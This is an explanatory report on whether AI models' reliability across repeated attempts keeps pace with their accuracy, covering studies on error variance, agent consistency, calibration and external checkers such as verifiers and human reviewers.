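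Extra reasoning effort helped far more with text than with images. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high, the share of sets it passed rose from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and symbol handling, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision. The researchers used a model to classify the wrong answers, and estimated that errors in reading images caused about 73% of them. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a gain from more reasoning in one kind of task will carry over to another.

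The researchers picked questions that earlier models had got wrong, so the 86% is not an estimate of everyday reliability. It is also a poor basis for comparing models with people, who answered only one version of each question, once. Without a calculator, they got 90.8% right. Someone with that accuracy whose errors were independent would give 16 right answers in a row only about 21% of the time.

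### Whether larger models fail more randomly

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how the mixture of random and persistent errors changes with size and with the length of a task. They usually ran each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. The researchers' main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance.

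The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, programming and safety questions. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This also held when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which had similar accuracy, so the tendency of harder questions to take more reasoning doesn't fully explain the result.

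In the Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, the share of variance fell as model size increased on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy.

Variance can make up a larger share of a larger model's error even when that model is less erratic. Suppose a small model has 60 units of error from bias and 40 from variance, and a large one has 2 and 8. The share from variance doubles from 40% to 80%, but the amount falls by four-fifths. Co-author Sohl-Dickstein has since stressed that the measure covers only the relative contribution of variance, not how the total error changes.

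*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the measure can be. A model that gets every question right eight times out of nine receives the worst possible score, 1, because all its errors count as variance. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and the right answer once gets a better score, 0.125. The researchers also used the original data to calculate four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three model families.

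The most useful result for a forecaster in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al.) is that averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. So if a larger share of a model's errors comes from variance, averaging can remove a larger share of them. This works for questions, but an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't average several attempts.

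### Accuracy and reliability across generations

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, which Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, is the best-known warning that progress might not bring reliability. They found that models did better on questions people find easy, but that no level of difficulty was low enough to guarantee a right answer. Larger and more heavily trained models were more accurate, but also less likely to avoid a question they couldn't answer. As OODA Loop's *Bigger AI chatbots more inclined to spew nonsense* explains, a larger share of their inaccurate responses were therefore wrong answers rather than avoided questions.

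In a hypothetical example, an old model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and avoids 40. A new model answers 70 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and avoids 5. Users get five more wrong answers from the new model, and the share of its failures that are wrong answers rather than avoided questions rises from a third to five-sixths. But an answer from the new model is less likely to be wrong (25 in 95, against 20 in 60). Calling the new model "less reliable" is fair only if a user would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

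The researchers later posted anecdotal examples of the same problems in o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In September 2025, Peter Kirgis of Princeton reported that GPT-5 guessed less often than o3 in a web search test, and that more of the answers it gave were right. The finding about easy questions has held up better. In *Humanity's First Exam*, questions that all four people solved were no easier for models than those that only three solved.

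Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, made the most thorough comparison across generations. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 general assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench. The overall reliability score is the average of three parts:

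- **Consistency:** whether five runs of a task give the same outcome, use similar actions and cost about the same.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Robustness:** whether it still succeeds when the researchers reword the task, change data formats or make tools fail.

They conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

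The figures in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* allow a more hopeful reading. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87, but the two have a correlation of about 0.92. A forecaster could therefore predict an agent's reliability ranking quite well from its accuracy alone.

The narrow range of reliability comes partly from how the researchers define it. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction p of its runs, its consistency of outcome is

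(2p − 1)²

This measure gives a score of 1 for five successes in five attempts, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. It also gives 1 for five failures, because the agent is then perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent, at 17%, scored 0.80, while an agent with 50% accuracy scored 0.55. An agent's consistency score can therefore fall as the agent becomes more accurate.

The correlation is also high partly because of how predictability is scored. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. The tracker is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for either side.

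Recent models have become better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on GAIA they have not become better at telling which tasks they will fail. On τ-bench, discarding an agent's least confident answers was hardly better than discarding answers at random for most models. Users therefore can't rely on a model's own confidence to predict which tasks it will fail.

### Two forecasts for the next generation

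One position is that gaps are passing effects of weak models, so trends in capability also forecast reliability. A model that is always right is also always consistent, and on this view models are moving towards that point. Several results support it:

- In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), models diagnosed the causes of failures in computer systems, with three runs each. OpenAI's stronger Sol solved only 2 to 7 points more cases at least once than its weaker Luna. But the share of cases solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%.
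- In *The "I Don't Know" Filter* (2026), agents that call software functions lost about 10% of their success rate by the fifth repeat on most benchmarks. In earlier work, some models had lost almost half by the fourth.
- Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, errors on single tries in *Humanity's First Exam* fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. The share of sets with 16 right answers rose from 49.7% to 73.7%.

If this position is right, the next generation will be more reliable by roughly the amount its accuracy implies. A successor that halved GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate on *Humanity's First Exam*, and whose failures persisted in the same way, should pass about 96% of the sets.

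The opposing position is that the gaps are lasting features of how models learn, so reliability has to be measured separately. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfect model would be reliable, but argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder ones. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. For example, one may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which its developers can find and guard against, while the other fails on different tasks every time.

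People who hold this view can also point to failures that models from different companies share, and to the weak effect of reasoning on vision. Past trends are also an uncertain guide. *Inverse Scaling*, a 2023 study of tasks on which larger models did worse, helped reveal cases where a trend reversed as models grew further. If this view is right, the next generation of models will score higher on single tries but improve much less at open-ended tasks they have to get right every time, and models with equal accuracy will continue to differ in reliability.

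The evidence favours the first position when the kind of task stays the same. In *Humanity's First Exam*, ranking the 18 models by single tries gives the same order as ranking them by 16 right answers, except for two swapped neighbouring pairs. The second position is stronger when forecasting from one kind of task to another. Claude Fable 5.1's pass rate was 46 percentage points higher on text-only sets than on sets with images, a gap that its overall accuracy doesn't show. Accuracy trends are therefore a reasonable basis for forecasting reliability on a familiar task, but a new kind of task needs its own repeated tests.

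Users also tend to give better models longer jobs. Since small errors add up over many steps, a model can become more reliable at each step while the jobs people give it fail as often as before.

### When something outside the model checks its work

The system people use may include tests, rules or a human reviewer as well as a model. A checker can keep the model's failures from reaching users, but how much this helps depends on the pattern of failure.

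If the two models that use 80% of explained concepts correctly each get up to five attempts per task and a checker that never makes a mistake, the model that fails at random completes 99.97% of its tasks. The model with fixed weak spots still completes only 80%, but the system reports the other 20% as unsolved instead of giving wrong answers. The gap then limits what the system can do without making its answers less trustworthy. Lean, which checks formal proofs, comes close to being an error-free checker.

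Most checkers make mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the system retries until the checker accepts an answer. For the model that fails at random, 97% of accepted answers are then right, by the same formula as for self-filtering.

When the other model always gets a concept wrong, each further attempt is another chance for the checker to accept a wrong answer. If the checker's errors are independent, the risk that it accepts at least one rises from 10% with one attempt to 41% with five. More attempts do help when the model's failures are random.

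Kirgis (2025), in *HAL lightning talk*, reports that across 2,184 recorded runs, agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could verify a candidate solution. Part of this difference may arise because tasks with checkable answers are easier.

Disagreement between a model's own answers can also be a warning sign. *The "I Don't Know" Filter* describes a small classifier that measures how much an agent's repeated outputs differ and flags cases where the agent seems unsure. The filter made agents more reliable across several benchmarks, and a classifier trained on one model worked almost as well on another. But such a filter can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time, and a second model may miss that mistake too.

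A human reviewer can catch some of these errors. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because someone reads its work before using it, but is unacceptable if it acts alone. But Schellaert argues in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that people trust models too much and fail to recognise wrong answers, even to easy questions. A forecast for the model and its reviewer together therefore requires testing how often the reviewer misses that model's mistakes, which a benchmark score for the model alone doesn't measure.
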